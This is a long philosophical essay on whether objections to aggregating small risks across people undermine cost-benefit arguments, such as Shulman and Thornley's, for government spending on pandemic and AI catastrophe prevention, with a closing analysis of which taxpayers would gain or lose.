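*Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno 2022) compares two cases. In the first, 1,000 people are on a ship that may sink and kill them all, and you can lower the probability of that by 0.001. In the second, 1,000 people have a dangerous disease, and you can give each of them a medicine that lowers their probability of dying by 0.001. In both cases, you save one person in expectation and improve each person's chance of survival by the same amount. But you have only a 0.1 percent chance of saving anyone on the ship, compared with about a 63 percent chance of saving at least one person with the medicine.

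Moreno puts extinction risks and AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) in the same group as the ship, because a misaligned superintelligent AI would affect everybody at once. She starts from a stricter view than Curran's, following the philosopher John Taurek, who denied that five deaths are worse than one, since there is nobody for whom they are worse. In the version she adopts, a rescuer who can save either five people or one should give both sides an even chance. She argues that someone who holds this view should still care about the difference between the ship and the disease, because it affects how likely we are to satisfy anyone's claim at all.

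For Arthur, the correlation changes the ex post calculation. Curran counts 100 million claims against death because the worst case would kill that many people. She then discounts each claim by 99.99995 percent, because the research changes the probability of that outcome by only five in ten million. Each claim then has one two-millionth of the strength of a patient's claim, so the patients win every one-against-one comparison, as they did ex ante.

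Curran thinks a partial aggregationist can't add up the discounted claims, mainly because of what Arthur could say to the ten patients. If the citizens' risks were independent, he could tell the patients that saving them would have meant letting about 50 other people die. He can't say that when the risk is correlated, because he is almost certain that he could have treated the patients without anyone else dying as a result. Curran also applies the sacrifice test again, and concludes that a person may not leave someone to die merely because the rescue would raise his own risk of death by five in ten million.

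Curran does not find it odd to treat two options so differently when they have the same expected number of lives. She thinks mathematical expectations have no moral importance of their own, and that we should rely on them only when they track what we can reasonably expect to happen.

The most contestable step in her argument is comparing the citizens' combined claim to the combined inconvenience of a crowd, a harm that nobody would ever bear. If the catastrophe happens, 100 million people each lose a whole life. That outcome is very improbable, which is a reason to discount the harm, but real people would still bear it. A citizen might also ask why the case for the research is weaker when his neighbours would die alongside him than when each of them faced the same risk separately, since his own prospects are the same either way.

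Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, finds a similar fault in a simpler ex post view, on which we consider only the claim of whoever would be worst off in each outcome. If a correlated risk is improbable enough, that claim becomes too weak to be relevant even to the claims of people with sore throats. A decision-maker would then cure the sore throats, no matter how many people the disaster would kill. Steuwer objects that this ignores how bad the worst case would be for everyone else in it. Curran avoids part of the difficulty by counting every citizen's claim, but because she compares those claims with a patient's one at a time, the fact that there are 100 million of them makes no difference.

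### The 181,500 lives

The same reasoning applies to Shulman and Thornley's calculation. On their cautious assumption, the package prevents a global catastrophe in 1 of every 1,000 worlds like ours. In that world it saves at least five-ninths of Americans, or about 183 million people. In the other 999 it saves nobody from such a catastrophe, so the most likely number of lives saved is zero. The average is roughly 181,500 lives, but there is no outcome in which the package saves about that many Americans from a global catastrophe.

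An official who had turned away a dying patient to pay for the package therefore couldn't justify this to her by saying that 181,500 other people would otherwise have died. Ex ante, he could point to a reduction of 0.055 percentage points in each American's risk of death. Ex post, he could point to the 183 million Americans who would die in the catastrophe, but he would have to discount each of their claims by 99.9 percent. Each person's claim is much weaker than the patient's on either approach, so a critic who allows no aggregation would save one patient rather than fund the package.

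The objection applies even when the beneficiaries are already alive. Curran is arguing against longtermists, but the 100 million people in her example are living citizens who face the risk during their own lifetimes. The critics' reasoning also doesn't depend on when people were born. Judging a claim ex ante requires only the change in a person's prospects, the sacrifice test compares one person's risk with another's, and the ex post discount depends on whether people's outcomes are correlated.

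Time matters to Curran's argument only where she explains why the reductions are so small. We can't predictably control what happens thousands of years from now, she argues, so we can improve a far-future person's prospects only by a tiny amount. That explanation doesn't apply to an American's risk over the next ten years. The reduction in that risk has to be estimated, and Shulman and Thornley's estimate is 1,100 times the reduction in Curran's example. The larger figure makes no difference to a pairwise comparison with a dying patient, but it does make the sacrifice test harder to apply, because Harry might reasonably hesitate over a road where he had a 1-in-1,800 chance of being killed.

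The package might also save people from lesser disasters. Moreno considers a similar objection, that a threat such as climate change would harm different people in different ways long before it caused extinction. She replies that longtermists cannot use this point, since they care about extinction mainly because of the people who would never be born. Her reply does not apply to Shulman and Thornley, because they count the people harmed before extinction.

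Suppose the pandemic items cut the yearly risk of another Covid-scale pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, the reduction at which they roughly pay for themselves. The chance of preventing at least one such pandemic within the decade would be just under 2 percent. That is many times the chance of preventing a global catastrophe, but still far too low for Arthur to tell his patients that he expected to save someone else. This reply helps the AI items less because there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

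### What should the money buy?

Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, writing for Rethink Priorities in 2023, turn the objection into a rule for spending. Philanthropists who want to do the most good usually try to save as many expected lives as they can per dollar. Fischer and his co-author think a contractualist should instead try to satisfy as many "relevant strength-weighted moral claims" as possible per dollar. They judge the strength of claims ex ante and leave out any too weak to be relevant.

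They illustrate the difference with a woman named Amy, who has a 50 percent chance of dying within an hour, and 200 other people, who each have a 1 percent chance. You can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's, but not both. Helping the 200 saves two lives in expectation, while helping Amy saves half a life. Fischer and his co-author nevertheless think a contractualist should probably help Amy, because her claim is so much stronger than any other single person's. But they think a contractualist could help 1,000 people who each had a 49 percent chance of dying instead of one person who had a 50 percent chance, so they don't hold that the largest claim always takes priority.

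The argument requires a 1 percent risk of death to be too minor to weigh against Amy's 50 percent risk, just as missing part of a football match is too minor to weigh against electric shocks. This comparison is hard to accept because nobody in the football audience will suffer anything worse than annoyance, while somebody among the 200 may well die. If their risks are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of them will die without help, compared with a 50 percent chance for Amy. A commenter on the post suggested that partial aggregationists could count any risk of death as relevant to any other, whatever the probabilities. The 200 claims would then add up and outweigh Amy's.

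Fischer and his co-author argue that large reductions in risk take precedence over tiny ones, then use this argument to compare charities that help the global poor with work on existential risk. They apply it to people already alive as well as to future people. Work on existential risk slightly lowers every living person's chance of dying, whereas malaria nets lower it much more for the people who receive them. A large distribution of nets is also almost certain to save several lives, even though nobody knows in advance whose.

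The critics concede that work on AI risk beats work on global poverty, even for a contractualist, if the probability of AI-caused extinction is high enough and spending can reduce it enough. They doubt that most people should believe both conditions hold. People often assume that efforts to prevent extinction might lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, and estimates of AI risk over the next few decades vary enormously.

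Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate is ten times that assumed reduction, so the comparison is closer than Fischer and his co-author suggest. A commenter on the post put the chance that a net saves an unusually vulnerable person's life at about 0.3 percent, and thought the average was much lower. Even the higher figure is only five or six times the package's benefit to each American. Arthur's patients, by contrast, gain about 2 million times as much as each citizen. If 0.3 percentage points is enough to give someone a strong claim, it isn't clear why 0.055 points should count for almost nothing. The nets also do better on a test that counts claims per dollar, since a net costs only a few dollars and the package costs about $1,200 per American.

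### Is a small risk of death like a headache?

Both arguments depend on treating a small chance of death as a minor harm when someone else faces a large one. Other philosophers, including some sympathetic to partial aggregation, reject this.

Norcross (1998) thinks most people would accept that, other things being equal, one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Five million such risks amount to five expected deaths, so anyone who agrees is already letting small risks add up to more than one person's life. He also says it is better for five million people to run this risk than for each of them to have a headache for a day. If "better than" is transitive, one death must then be better than five million day-long headaches, a conclusion most critics of aggregation want to avoid.

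Norcross states his principle for risks in general, but it is easier to accept when the risks are independent. There is then a better than 99 percent chance that at least one of the five million will die, so choosing one certain death instead looks sensible. If the risk is correlated, almost certainly nobody will die, and choosing one certain death to avoid it looks less sensible. The example is therefore stronger evidence against Curran's ex ante verdict than against her ex post one.

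Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, accepts partial aggregation but argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people, even when we could instead save a few people from certainly suffering the same harm. He rejects the usual ex ante view because it gives implausibly high priority to people we can identify over people we can't. He also rejects the usual ex post view because he thinks it fails to respect the separateness of persons, the idea that critics of aggregation most often claim to defend. His alternative distinguishes three senses in which a claim can be strong.

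If Francis is right, Curran has not covered every position open to a sceptic. A sceptic could hold that no number of headaches outweighs a death and still accept that many small risks of death outweigh a few certain deaths.

### Discount first, or judge relevance first?

There is also a dispute about the order of two steps in the ex post method. Curran discounts each citizen's claim for improbability and then asks whether what remains is relevant to a patient's claim. Kacper Kowalczyk pointed out to her that a partial aggregationist could reverse the steps. The citizens and the patients would all be dying, so before any discount their claims are equally strong and plainly relevant to one another. Arthur could then add up 100 million claims and discount the total by the change in probability. He would get the equivalent of 50 deaths, which outweighs ten.

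The same change would restore Shulman and Thornley's figure. An official would start with the 183 million Americans who would die in the catastrophe, accept that each has a claim relevant to anyone else's claim against death, and multiply by 1 in 1,000. The result is about 183,000 lives, which matches their total apart from rounding.

Curran answers with an example. A government could save a great many travellers time by letting planes fly over a remote island with one inhabitant, which would expose him to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. This seems perfectly acceptable. But if officials must judge relevance before discounting, they have to compare the travellers' convenience with the islander's death. Convenience is not relevant to death, so they would have to ignore the travellers and ban the route, however small the risk. Under this rule, a government could never impose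 any risk of serious harm for minor benefits, which would make it impossibly cautious.

The case works against judging relevance once for all possible outcomes together. Steuwer describes a different procedure, in which we judge relevance within each possible outcome, then discount the claims, and then add them. The travellers' claims don't count in the rare outcome where a plane hits the islander, but they count in full in every other outcome, because nobody's life is at stake there. With enough travellers the route can open, so Curran's objection fails. The 100 million citizens' claims would still add up, because each citizen has a claim against death in the outcome where they die.

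A sceptic about aggregation can't comfortably adopt that procedure either, which is a problem for the cost-benefit case. Steuwer's main example is a miner named Anne, who will die unless somebody pays for a rescue. The same money could cure a very large number of sore throats. If the rescue is certain to work, the sore throats are irrelevant and Anne should be saved. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the rescue would fail, the sore throats all count in that outcome, because Anne would gain nothing from the attempt. With enough sore throats, 1 percent of their total will exceed 99 percent of Anne's claim, so a small chance of failure would be enough to justify leaving her in the mine. Anyone who wants to free Jones from the transmitter room, whatever the size of the audience, has to reject this, because no real rescue is certain to succeed.

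Steuwer rejects the procedure too, along with the alternative of judging relevance across different outcomes. He concludes that nobody has yet worked out a satisfactory ex post version of partial aggregation, which he thinks strengthens the case for judging claims ex ante. This helps critics of Shulman and Thornley by removing a way of restoring the 181,500, but it also casts doubt on half of Curran's argument, because her ex post verdicts belong to the family of views he finds unsatisfactory.

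The ordering problem is difficult to avoid because people constantly expose one another to negligible risks of death for small benefits. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* reports Dougherty's argument that anyone who accepts this cannot consistently refuse to put many people's small benefits ahead of one person's life. If a million people each run a one-in-a-million risk for a minor convenience, there will be one death on average and a million small conveniences. The paper replies that Dougherty's argument relies on an ambiguity about what exactly is permissible, so a critic of aggregation can hold both beliefs.

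### What if the danger is already high?

The citizens in Arthur's case start with a very low risk. Many people who worry about AI think the risk from AI is far higher, so the example might seem unfair to them.

Curran replies that the claims are weak because the spending reduces each person's risk so little, not because of the level the risk starts from. Lowering someone's risk of death from 20 percent to 19.9 percent improves her prospects by the same 0.1 percentage points as lowering it from 0.1 percent to zero. A high risk leaves more room for a large reduction but doesn't guarantee one.

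She allows two exceptions. Her argument doesn't apply to measures that are very likely to affect the future, such as leaving money in trust. And if people facing a high risk count as badly off, their claims might deserve extra weight even when the available help is small. The second exception does little to favor the AI research over treating Arthur's patients, because those patients face certain death and their claims would get at least as much extra weight.

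Moreno is more open to work on catastrophic risk. She thinks someone who rejects aggregation can support efforts to reduce extinction risks if those efforts are likely enough to succeed. Such a person would probably focus on the near and medium term, where our actions are more likely to make a difference. This fits Shulman and Thornley's ten-year horizon, although Moreno gives no figure for how likely success must be.

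### The volcano

These arguments also seem to rule out much of what governments rightly do. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, raises this problem against her own position. In her example, a volcano above a city of 10 million people has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing everyone there. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger. A patient named Donald will die without an expensive treatment, and the government can't afford both. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation but would almost certainly save nobody. If Arthur should treat his patients, then by the same reasoning the government should treat Donald and leave the volcano alone.

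Curran says this is hard for a contractualist to accept. It is especially awkward for anyone using her argument against Shulman and Thornley, because the two risk reductions are so close. The engineering project cuts each resident's chance of dying by 0.05 percentage points, and Shulman and Thornley's package cuts each American's by 0.055. Anyone who thinks the government should deal with the volcano needs another reason to object to the package.

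Curran tries to supply one by judging whole programmes instead of single projects. A single project is like one ticket in a lottery whose prize is saving 100,000 lives, and the holder doesn't expect to win. A national programme of flood walls and evacuation plans is more like holding tickets in many lotteries. The government can reasonably expect to win at least one and so save people, whose ex post claims then need little discount.

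She doubts that this will work for catastrophic risks, because the number of projects would have to be impractically large. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure supports her doubt. A government would need about 1,200 independent programmes, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe, to have a 70 percent chance of preventing one.

Curran acknowledges difficulties with the programme defence. Even a 70 percent chance of saving lives would not be enough under strict pairwise comparison, because a claim discounted by 30 percent is still weaker than Donald's. A partial aggregationist could allow the programme, since claims that strong are relevant to Donald's. Unless the money had a much better use, the defence could also justify adding a useless project to a successful programme, because the programme as a whole would still be likely to save lives. An official could attach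 AI safety research to the flood defences in the same way and declare the combination justified.

Curran's other defence is that it matters why the chance of saving anyone is low. Engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings save lives in an earthquake, but not whether one will come. Over a long enough period one probably will, so the chance that the buildings save somebody grows with time. She thinks efforts to prevent far-future catastrophes are different, because our doubts about whether they work at all do not shrink as we look further ahead.

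The contrast is less clear for people alive today. Good protective equipment is like an earthquake-resistant building because it would help if a pandemic came. Research into controlling very powerful AI systems has no comparable record. But counting only people alive today limits how far ahead we can count benefits in either case. Even if the government repeated the package every decade for 80 years, with the same effect each time, the chance that it ever prevented a global catastrophe would be below 1 percent, and most of the people counted would be dead by then.

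Curran accepts that some readers will take her argument as a reason to reject scepticism about aggregation. If sceptics must turn down AI research, and perhaps the prevention of natural disasters too, that may be further evidence that their views are insensitive to how much is at stake, or that no government could follow them. She does not choose between abandoning the scepticism and abandoning the research. She is still inclined to think that a plausible moral theory should put one person's life ahead of any number of minor inconveniences, and should at least permit us to deal with catastrophic risks. She suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently do both.

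## Where the cost-benefit test adds up different people's risks

Someone can reject aggregation and still accept part of a cost-benefit test. Contractualists don't object to the part that weighs one person's money against the same person's risk. They object to three sums that come later in the calculation.

### One person's money and one person's risk

A woman who pays $1,000 to cut her annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000 bears the cost and gets the benefit herself. If she buys the same reduction every year for ten years, she can add up the payments and the reductions, because all of them are hers.

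Much of the economics of valuing life studies choices like this one. Linnerooth's *The Value of Human Life* reviews four models of what a person would pay for a better chance of living. In each, the consumer knows the probability of dying early and has control over it. The risk from AI fits these models badly, because experts disagree about its size and no individual can do much about it. That makes any price for it less reliable, but a person who pays to reduce her own share of the risk is still spending her own money on her own safety.

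### Three sums across people

The comparison concerns only one person until an analyst multiplies the risk reduction by the number of people who get it. Shulman and Thornley multiply a reduction of 0.055 percentage points by 330 million Americans to get 181,500 expected lives saved. *Valuing Life* notes that agencies can partly avoid putting a price on life by calculating a programme's cost per expected life saved. But they would still have to add up different people's risks to find the expected number of lives saved.

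The VSL itself also aggregates across people. Agencies estimate one figure, mainly from the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs, and apply it to everybody instead of asking each taxpayer what she would pay. Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration's analysis of a rule on mammogram quality. The agency valued each death avoided at $5 million, although it recognized that the underlying studies had looked mostly at male blue-collar workers of about 30.

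A rule can also pass the test while leaving some people worse off. Suppose half the residents of a town would each pay $1,500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, and the other half would each pay only $500. The average is $1,000, which gives a VSL of $10 million. A rule that removes the risk for $900 per resident passes the test because the average benefit is larger than the cost, but half the residents pay $900 for something worth $500 to them.

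The last sum compares the gains with the losses. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The town's rule isn't one, since half the residents lose $400 each. It does meet a weaker standard, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A policy meets the Kaldor-Hicks standard if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Each winner in the town gains $600, so she could give $400 to a loser and keep $200. The standard doesn't require her to actually do so.

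To a contractualist, it matters a great deal whether the loser is actually compensated. If the winners compensate the losers, every resident is at least as well off as before, and the town can justify the rule to each of them. The total then shows only that there is enough money to do this. If nobody pays, the town has to tell a loser that other people's gains are bigger than her loss, which is the kind of reason contractualists reject. People who aren't contractualists can reject it too. The philosopher John Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, thought most people already recognized that the compensation test is invalid unless somebody actually pays the compensation.

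Could the unpaid version still work as a measure of total well-being? Broome shows what that would require. Let m be the sum of money that measures a person's gain or loss, and v the value of a dollar to her. The change in total well-being is then

v₁m₁ + v₂m₂ + v₃m₃ + …

A cost-benefit analyst adds up the m's and leaves out the v's, which assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everybody. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) notes in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the wealthy. If the losers in the town are poorer and a dollar matters three times as much to them, their loss of $400 outweighs a gain of $600, and the rule reduces total well-being. For this reason, Broome (2024), in *The value of life in the social cost of carbon*, wants analysts to weight people's willingness to pay. Weights would give a better total, but a critic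 of aggregation objects to using any total to decide.

### Two policies with the same score

Suppose a government can afford only one of two policies. One would save 200 people from certain death. The other would remove a 1 in 1.65 million risk of death from each of 330 million people, which also averts 200 deaths in expectation. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, each policy is worth $2 billion. That is $10 million per person under the first policy and about $6 per person under the second.

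A tie is already bad for the 200, and a tiny change would make the test favor the second policy. If that policy instead removed a risk of 1 in 1.6 million, it would avert about 206 expected deaths. An extra reduction of about 1 in 53 million in everybody else's risk would therefore be enough to let the 200 die.

A contractualist who judges ex ante saves the 200. As in Arthur's case, a contractualist who judges ex post also saves them if the 330 million people face one shared risk, though she might not if their risks were independent. So contractualists disagree most with a constant VSL when risks are correlated, as the worst risks from AI are.

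An economist may object that the VSL is a price for small risks and doesn't apply to people who are certain to die. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* explicitly excludes the coal miner trapped in a cave-in and the child in kidney failure. People at high risk can also be expected to pay a different price for the same reduction in risk. In an example from *Willingness to Pay*, a man playing Russian roulette would pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet. With three bullets left, he would still have an even chance of dying, and his money would be worth less to him if he were dead.

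The protest is fair, but accepting it means giving up the constant VSL. If a large risk reduction for one person is worth more than small reductions across a population that save the same expected number of lives, the analyst needs a rule for how much more. She can't derive that rule from people's willingness to pay to reduce small risks, and choosing one means taking a side in the dispute about aggregation. In a related result from economics, *Public Policy Toward Life Saving* (1979) shows that spending a health budget to save the most lives can conflict with spending it according to people's own willingness to pay.

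### Jones's single taxpayer

Such a pair of policies can't arise in Jones's model, because it has only one person in it. She gives up some consumption for extra safety and considers whether the exchange suits her. That looks just like the trade-off contractualists allow.

The person in Jones's model stands for a whole country. In his formula the risk depends on the number of people multiplied by what each spends, and he chooses units in which the number of people is 1. So whenever she gives up a dollar, every American gives up a dollar. A real taxpayer who spent a dollar by herself would have almost no effect on the risk, which is why Shulman and Thornley call catastrophe prevention a collective action problem. The model is easier to interpret as a vote among identical people on a tax they would all pay. If such a tax is good for one of them, it is good for each of them, so nobody has a complaint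 and there is no need to add up different people's claims.

Real taxpayers differ in how long they have left to live. Jones bases the value of life on a 40-year-old with 40 years left, and counts only 30 of those years because the danger arrives after ten. By the same reasoning, someone with ten years left has no years to protect, yet she would pay the same share of her income as everyone else. Many people are in roughly that position. According to the population projection that Shulman and Thornley use, 6.45 percent of Americans alive today, or about 21 million people, will die of other causes within the decade. Averaging them in with everyone else hides, but doesn't answer, their objection that they would pay for protection they wouldn't live to benefit from.

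Jones does something similar when he allows for future generations. He adds their welfare to the value that the one person places on surviving, so other people's lives count as part of what she stands to lose. With his numbers, this triples the value she places on surviving.

### Broome's sealed box

Broome objects for a different reason, that using the VSL takes advantage of people's ignorance. Under the compensation test, the cost of a project to someone is the smallest payment that would make up for what she loses. No payment would make up for immediate death, because a dead person can't spend it, so any project that is certain to kill someone has an infinite cost. Broome agrees that this can't be a reason to reject every such project, since one of them might spare millions of people great suffering. To avoid the infinite cost, the economist E. J. Mishan had proposed that the government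 work out the compensation before anyone knows who will die, when each person faces only a small risk and will accept a finite sum. Later writers took this approach for granted.

Broome thinks this amounts to a trick on people. Suppose a computer has worked out who will die and put their names in a sealed box. Officials have to reject the project if they open the box, but can approve it if they leave it shut. Or suppose the government plans to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease that is fatal if untreated. It knows from laboratory tests who has the disease but hasn't told them, so it can still compensate them cheaply for a small extra risk. Finally, suppose people ignore any risk as small as 1 in 10 million and ask for no compensation. A government could then kill five people at random in a country of 50 million and record the cost as zero.

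He concludes that we should value a project by what it actually does to people, ex post, rather than by the expectations it creates. The government may not know who will die, but it knows that somebody will, and that no sum would compensate that person. He thinks this shows that money is a poor measure of how bad death is, not that life is infinitely valuable. Similarly, if no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, that would show only that roses are a poor measure of the loss.

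*How to value a person's life* explains why the compensation someone needs for a risk of death grows faster than the risk. The more likely she is to die, the less use she can expect to get from money. The payment she needs for accepting a probability p of dying is proportional to p ÷ (1 − p), under the simplifying assumptions that money is worthless to her once she is dead and that each dollar is equally valuable to her while she is alive. If she wants $1,000 to accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, she will want about $10 million to accept an even chance of death and about $990 million to accept a 99 percent chance, and no amount will be enough for her to accept certain death.

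A critic of aggregation can't simply borrow Broome's argument, because Broome accepts that a project may well be an improvement on balance when some people's gains are set against other people's losses. One of his examples even counts against ex ante contractualism. One project will kill a single known person, and another will kill a thousand people who can't yet be identified. Mishan's method favors the second project because its victims would accept small payments today, which Broome takes as evidence that the method is wrong. But an ex ante contractualist who compares the known victim's certain death with each other person's small risk will also choose the second project.

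A constant VSL works better in that example, because an analyst who counts $10 million per expected death will spare the thousand. But she gets this result only by adding up deaths instead of asking what compensation each person would demand.

The argument from ignorance also has less force against preventing a catastrophe, because Broome relies on the government knowing that somebody will die. If a sealed list named the Americans whom the package will save from a global catastrophe, it would almost certainly be blank, even on Shulman and Thornley's figures. Reading it would therefore almost always give officials a reason to keep the money. The objection is stronger if they raise the money by closing the treatment centre, because somebody will certainly die as a result.

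### Lives, or a collection of risks?

Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, makes a rights-based objection to pricing lives. You may not shoot someone even if his death is worth $10 million to you and the official value of a life is lower. Yet people now commonly argue that a polluter may keep doing something that kills people if stopping would cost more than the monetary value of their lives. She thinks the two cases are treated differently because of the invention of the "statistical person", who is nobody's sister or daughter and whose life therefore seems acceptable to price.

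Analysts usually reply that they are pricing small risks, not lives. Heinzerling thinks their practice is inconsistent with this. They never add anything for the loss of life itself. They usually discount from the probable date of death rather than the date someone imposes the risk. They also divide a statistical life into years, although a risk is not made up of years.

The point about adding something for death is weak. A woman who pays to reduce her risk of dying does so because dying would be bad for her, so adding something for the death would count the same loss twice. The point about years is better, and it applies to Shulman and Thornley. They give every expected death the same value, whatever the person's age, and then credit 80 percent of the total to Americans now alive because that is their share of the years saved. That is a reasonable estimate if lives and years are a single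 stock to be divided, but it is an odd way to describe 330 million people's separate risks.

Her most useful observation for the dispute about aggregation is that analysts move between the two descriptions. They defend the price by talking about small risks that people can sensibly trade for money, but they report the benefit in lives. They get from risks to lives by adding up different people's risks, so they are still aggregating even if they call the result a collection of risks.

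Heinzerling's argument is unlikely to help anyone who wants to spend less on averting catastrophes, because she complains that pricing lives lets governments tolerate deaths they ought to prevent. Her argument also concerns harms that some people inflict on others. A company whose AI system threatened the public would be inflicting such a harm, so her view might support regulating the company whatever a cost-benefit test showed. Her view would give less support to defences against a natural pandemic.

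### Whose choices does the VSL respect?

The main defence of the VSL is that it comes from people's decisions about their own lives. Its defenders trace the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. As Heinzerling summarizes it, people can think rationally about a small change in risk but struggle to do so about what they would pay to escape certain death.

Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, develops the defence with what he calls the Easy Cases, in which the people protected must pay for the protection. Suppose a new rule makes a water company's customers slightly safer but adds $100 to each bill. If each customer would pay only $50 for the safer water, forcing them to buy it hardly helps them. Sunstein argues that concern for welfare and respect for autonomy both support using willingness to pay in such cases, though he acknowledges problems such as imperfect information.

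Whether the defence works matters a great deal for regulation. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, calls the VSL the most influential parameter in calculating the benefits of government regulations. If the official figure is far above what people would pay, governments will make them buy safety they don't want, and if it is far below, governments will deny them safety they would have bought.

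It also partly answers Broome. Somebody deciding whether to cross a road can't consult a list of the pedestrians who will be run over this year. She has to act on her prospects, and it would be strange to accuse her of playing a trick on herself. The official with the sealed box differs because he could open it. Broome denies that this matters, since we only need to wait to find out who dies, but neither the pedestrian nor the official can base a decision on what they will learn later.

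All of this defends a trade-off between one person's own money and her own risk. A woman who would pay $6 to remove a 1-in-1.65-million risk has shown how much the reduction is worth to her, but not that 330 million payments of $6 outweigh the lives of 200 strangers, since she wasn't choosing between those. The question doesn't arise in the Easy Cases, where each person pays for her own protection. When somebody else bears part of the cost, respect for the beneficiaries' choices doesn't settle whether he should bear it.

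*Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* proposes that economists replace the term VSL with people's willingness to swap other goods and services for a tiny reduction in their chance of sudden death. The new name would describe more accurately what each person reveals, and would make it harder to mistake the $2 billion total for something any individual had chosen.

Using one VSL for everyone also conflicts with respecting people's own trade-offs. Heinzerling quotes Viscusi's argument that the Department of Transportation should value airline passengers' lives more highly than those of people killed in car crashes, because the passengers have higher incomes. That follows if the figure is supposed to reflect what each group would pay, though many people will find it offensive. A single average treats rich and poor lives as equally valuable, which is a good reason to use it, but using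 it for the sake of fairness overrides the individual choices that were supposed to justify the figure.

### Do Shulman and Thornley defend the sums?

The paper never mentions contractualism or the objection to adding up small benefits. It discusses aggregation only in the sense of combining several people's forecasts. The sum across people is part of the definition of the value of a statistical life (VSL), and the rest of the calculation is just multiplication.

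Shulman and Thornley's discussion of altruism cites an even purer example of summing, a Department of Justice analysis of rules on access for disabled people. The department noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies on average to make buildings accessible. A contractualist would probably support the rules too, but she would point to what access means to each wheelchair user and wouldn't need to add up what everyone else would pay.

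Their appeal to what voters would accept doesn't supply the missing justification either, because most citizens can support a policy that costs a minority far more than it is worth to them.

Shulman and Thornley come closest to the issue when they discuss individual citizens. They write that because cost-benefit analysis rests largely on willingness to pay, policies based on it tend not to ask citizens to pay much more than is in their own interests. They add that even entirely self-interested Americans have reason to want more spending on catastrophes. The words "tend" and "much more" allow for some people to lose. Someone could also accept these claims about individual citizens while denying that 330 million small risks are as bad as 181,500 deaths. Shulman and Thornley don't consider whether the claims would be enough to justify the spending without adding up the risks.

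## The reply that each taxpayer gains more than she pays

*So severe and close restraint* sets out the objection that cost-benefit analysis fails to justify policies to everyone they affect. A government could answer this objection by showing each American that the package is worth more to her than it costs her.

### One American's share

Shulman and Thornley don't work out what the package is worth to one person, but their inputs are enough to calculate it. Dividing the $400 billion ceiling by 330 million people gives a cost of about $1,212 each. In return, each person's risk of dying in a global catastrophe this decade falls by 0.055 percentage points. At $7 million, their lowest VSL, that reduction is worth $3,850. If a person pays everything on the first day and gets the protection ten years later, as Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume, discounting at 7 percent lowers its value to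 about $1,960, which still leaves her about $750 better off.

For everybody to gain, the following has to be true of each person:

her own fall in risk × her own VSL > her own payment

(The left side needs discounting if the protection comes later than the payment.)

The risk reduction, the payment and the value of a statistical life (VSL) all vary from person to person. A nurse who would be exposed to a new virus early may get more protection from the pandemic items than a rancher who lives miles from anyone. Even if the risk reduction and the payment were the same for everyone, the VSL would still differ. With equal payments and the cautious timing, anyone whose VSL is below about $4.3 million loses. There are surely many such people, who would pay less than $430 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death.

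The break-even VSL depends heavily on the cautious assumptions. If taxpayers paid about $121 a year and their risk fell steadily over the decade, it would be about $2.2 million. If the package removed 0.5 percentage points of catastrophic risk, which is Shulman and Thornley's best estimate, the break-even VSL would be about $870,000 even with the cautious timing.

### Who would lose

People with low incomes are the most obvious losers from equal payments, since $1,212 is a much bigger sacrifice for them. Suppose that a person's VSL is proportional to her income and that someone with an average income has a VSL of $7 million.

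| Income | Value of her own risk reduction | If everyone pays $1,212 | If tax is proportional to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | $979 | loses $233 | gains $373 |
| Average | $1,957 | gains $745 | gains $745 |
| Three times the average | $5,871 | gains $4,659 | gains $2,235 |

With a proportional tax, nobody loses because of her income alone, since everyone's benefit is about 1.6 times her bill. This holds only if VSL rises as fast as income. If someone with four times the average income had only twice the average VSL, she would pay about $4,850 for protection worth about $3,910. If VSL followed that pattern across incomes, everyone with more than about 2.6 times the average income would lose, and a more progressive tax would lower that threshold.

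The figure of $1,212 divides the cost among everyone, including children. If only adults pay, and they are about three-quarters of the population, each owes about $1,616, which is still less than $1,960, but not by much. Most parents will count their children's safety as part of what they are buying, but an adult without children pays about $400 for the safety of other people's children.

Age is a bigger problem. Under the cautious timing, someone who dies within ten years pays the full amount and gets nothing. Shulman and Thornley's adjustment for Americans alive today cuts the total benefit by a fifth, which lowers the average to about $1,570 a person and raises the break-even VSL to about $5.4 million. Older people gain less than this average. Suppose the right VSL is $7 million for someone with 44 years left, which is roughly the American average implied by Shulman and Thornley's data,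 and that VSL falls in proportion to the years remaining. With equal payments, a person would then need about 27 years of life left at the end of the decade to break even, so most people now over 45 or so would lose. If the payments and the protection were both spread over the decade, she would need only about 14 years left today, and mostly people past their early seventies would lose.

Assuming that willingness to pay is strictly proportional to remaining years of life probably understates the package's value to older people. They often have savings and fewer things to spend them on, so they may be willing to pay more for each remaining year than younger people are. A government could also help older taxpayers by collecting the tax annually, so that nobody pays for years she doesn't live to see, and by exempting the very old.

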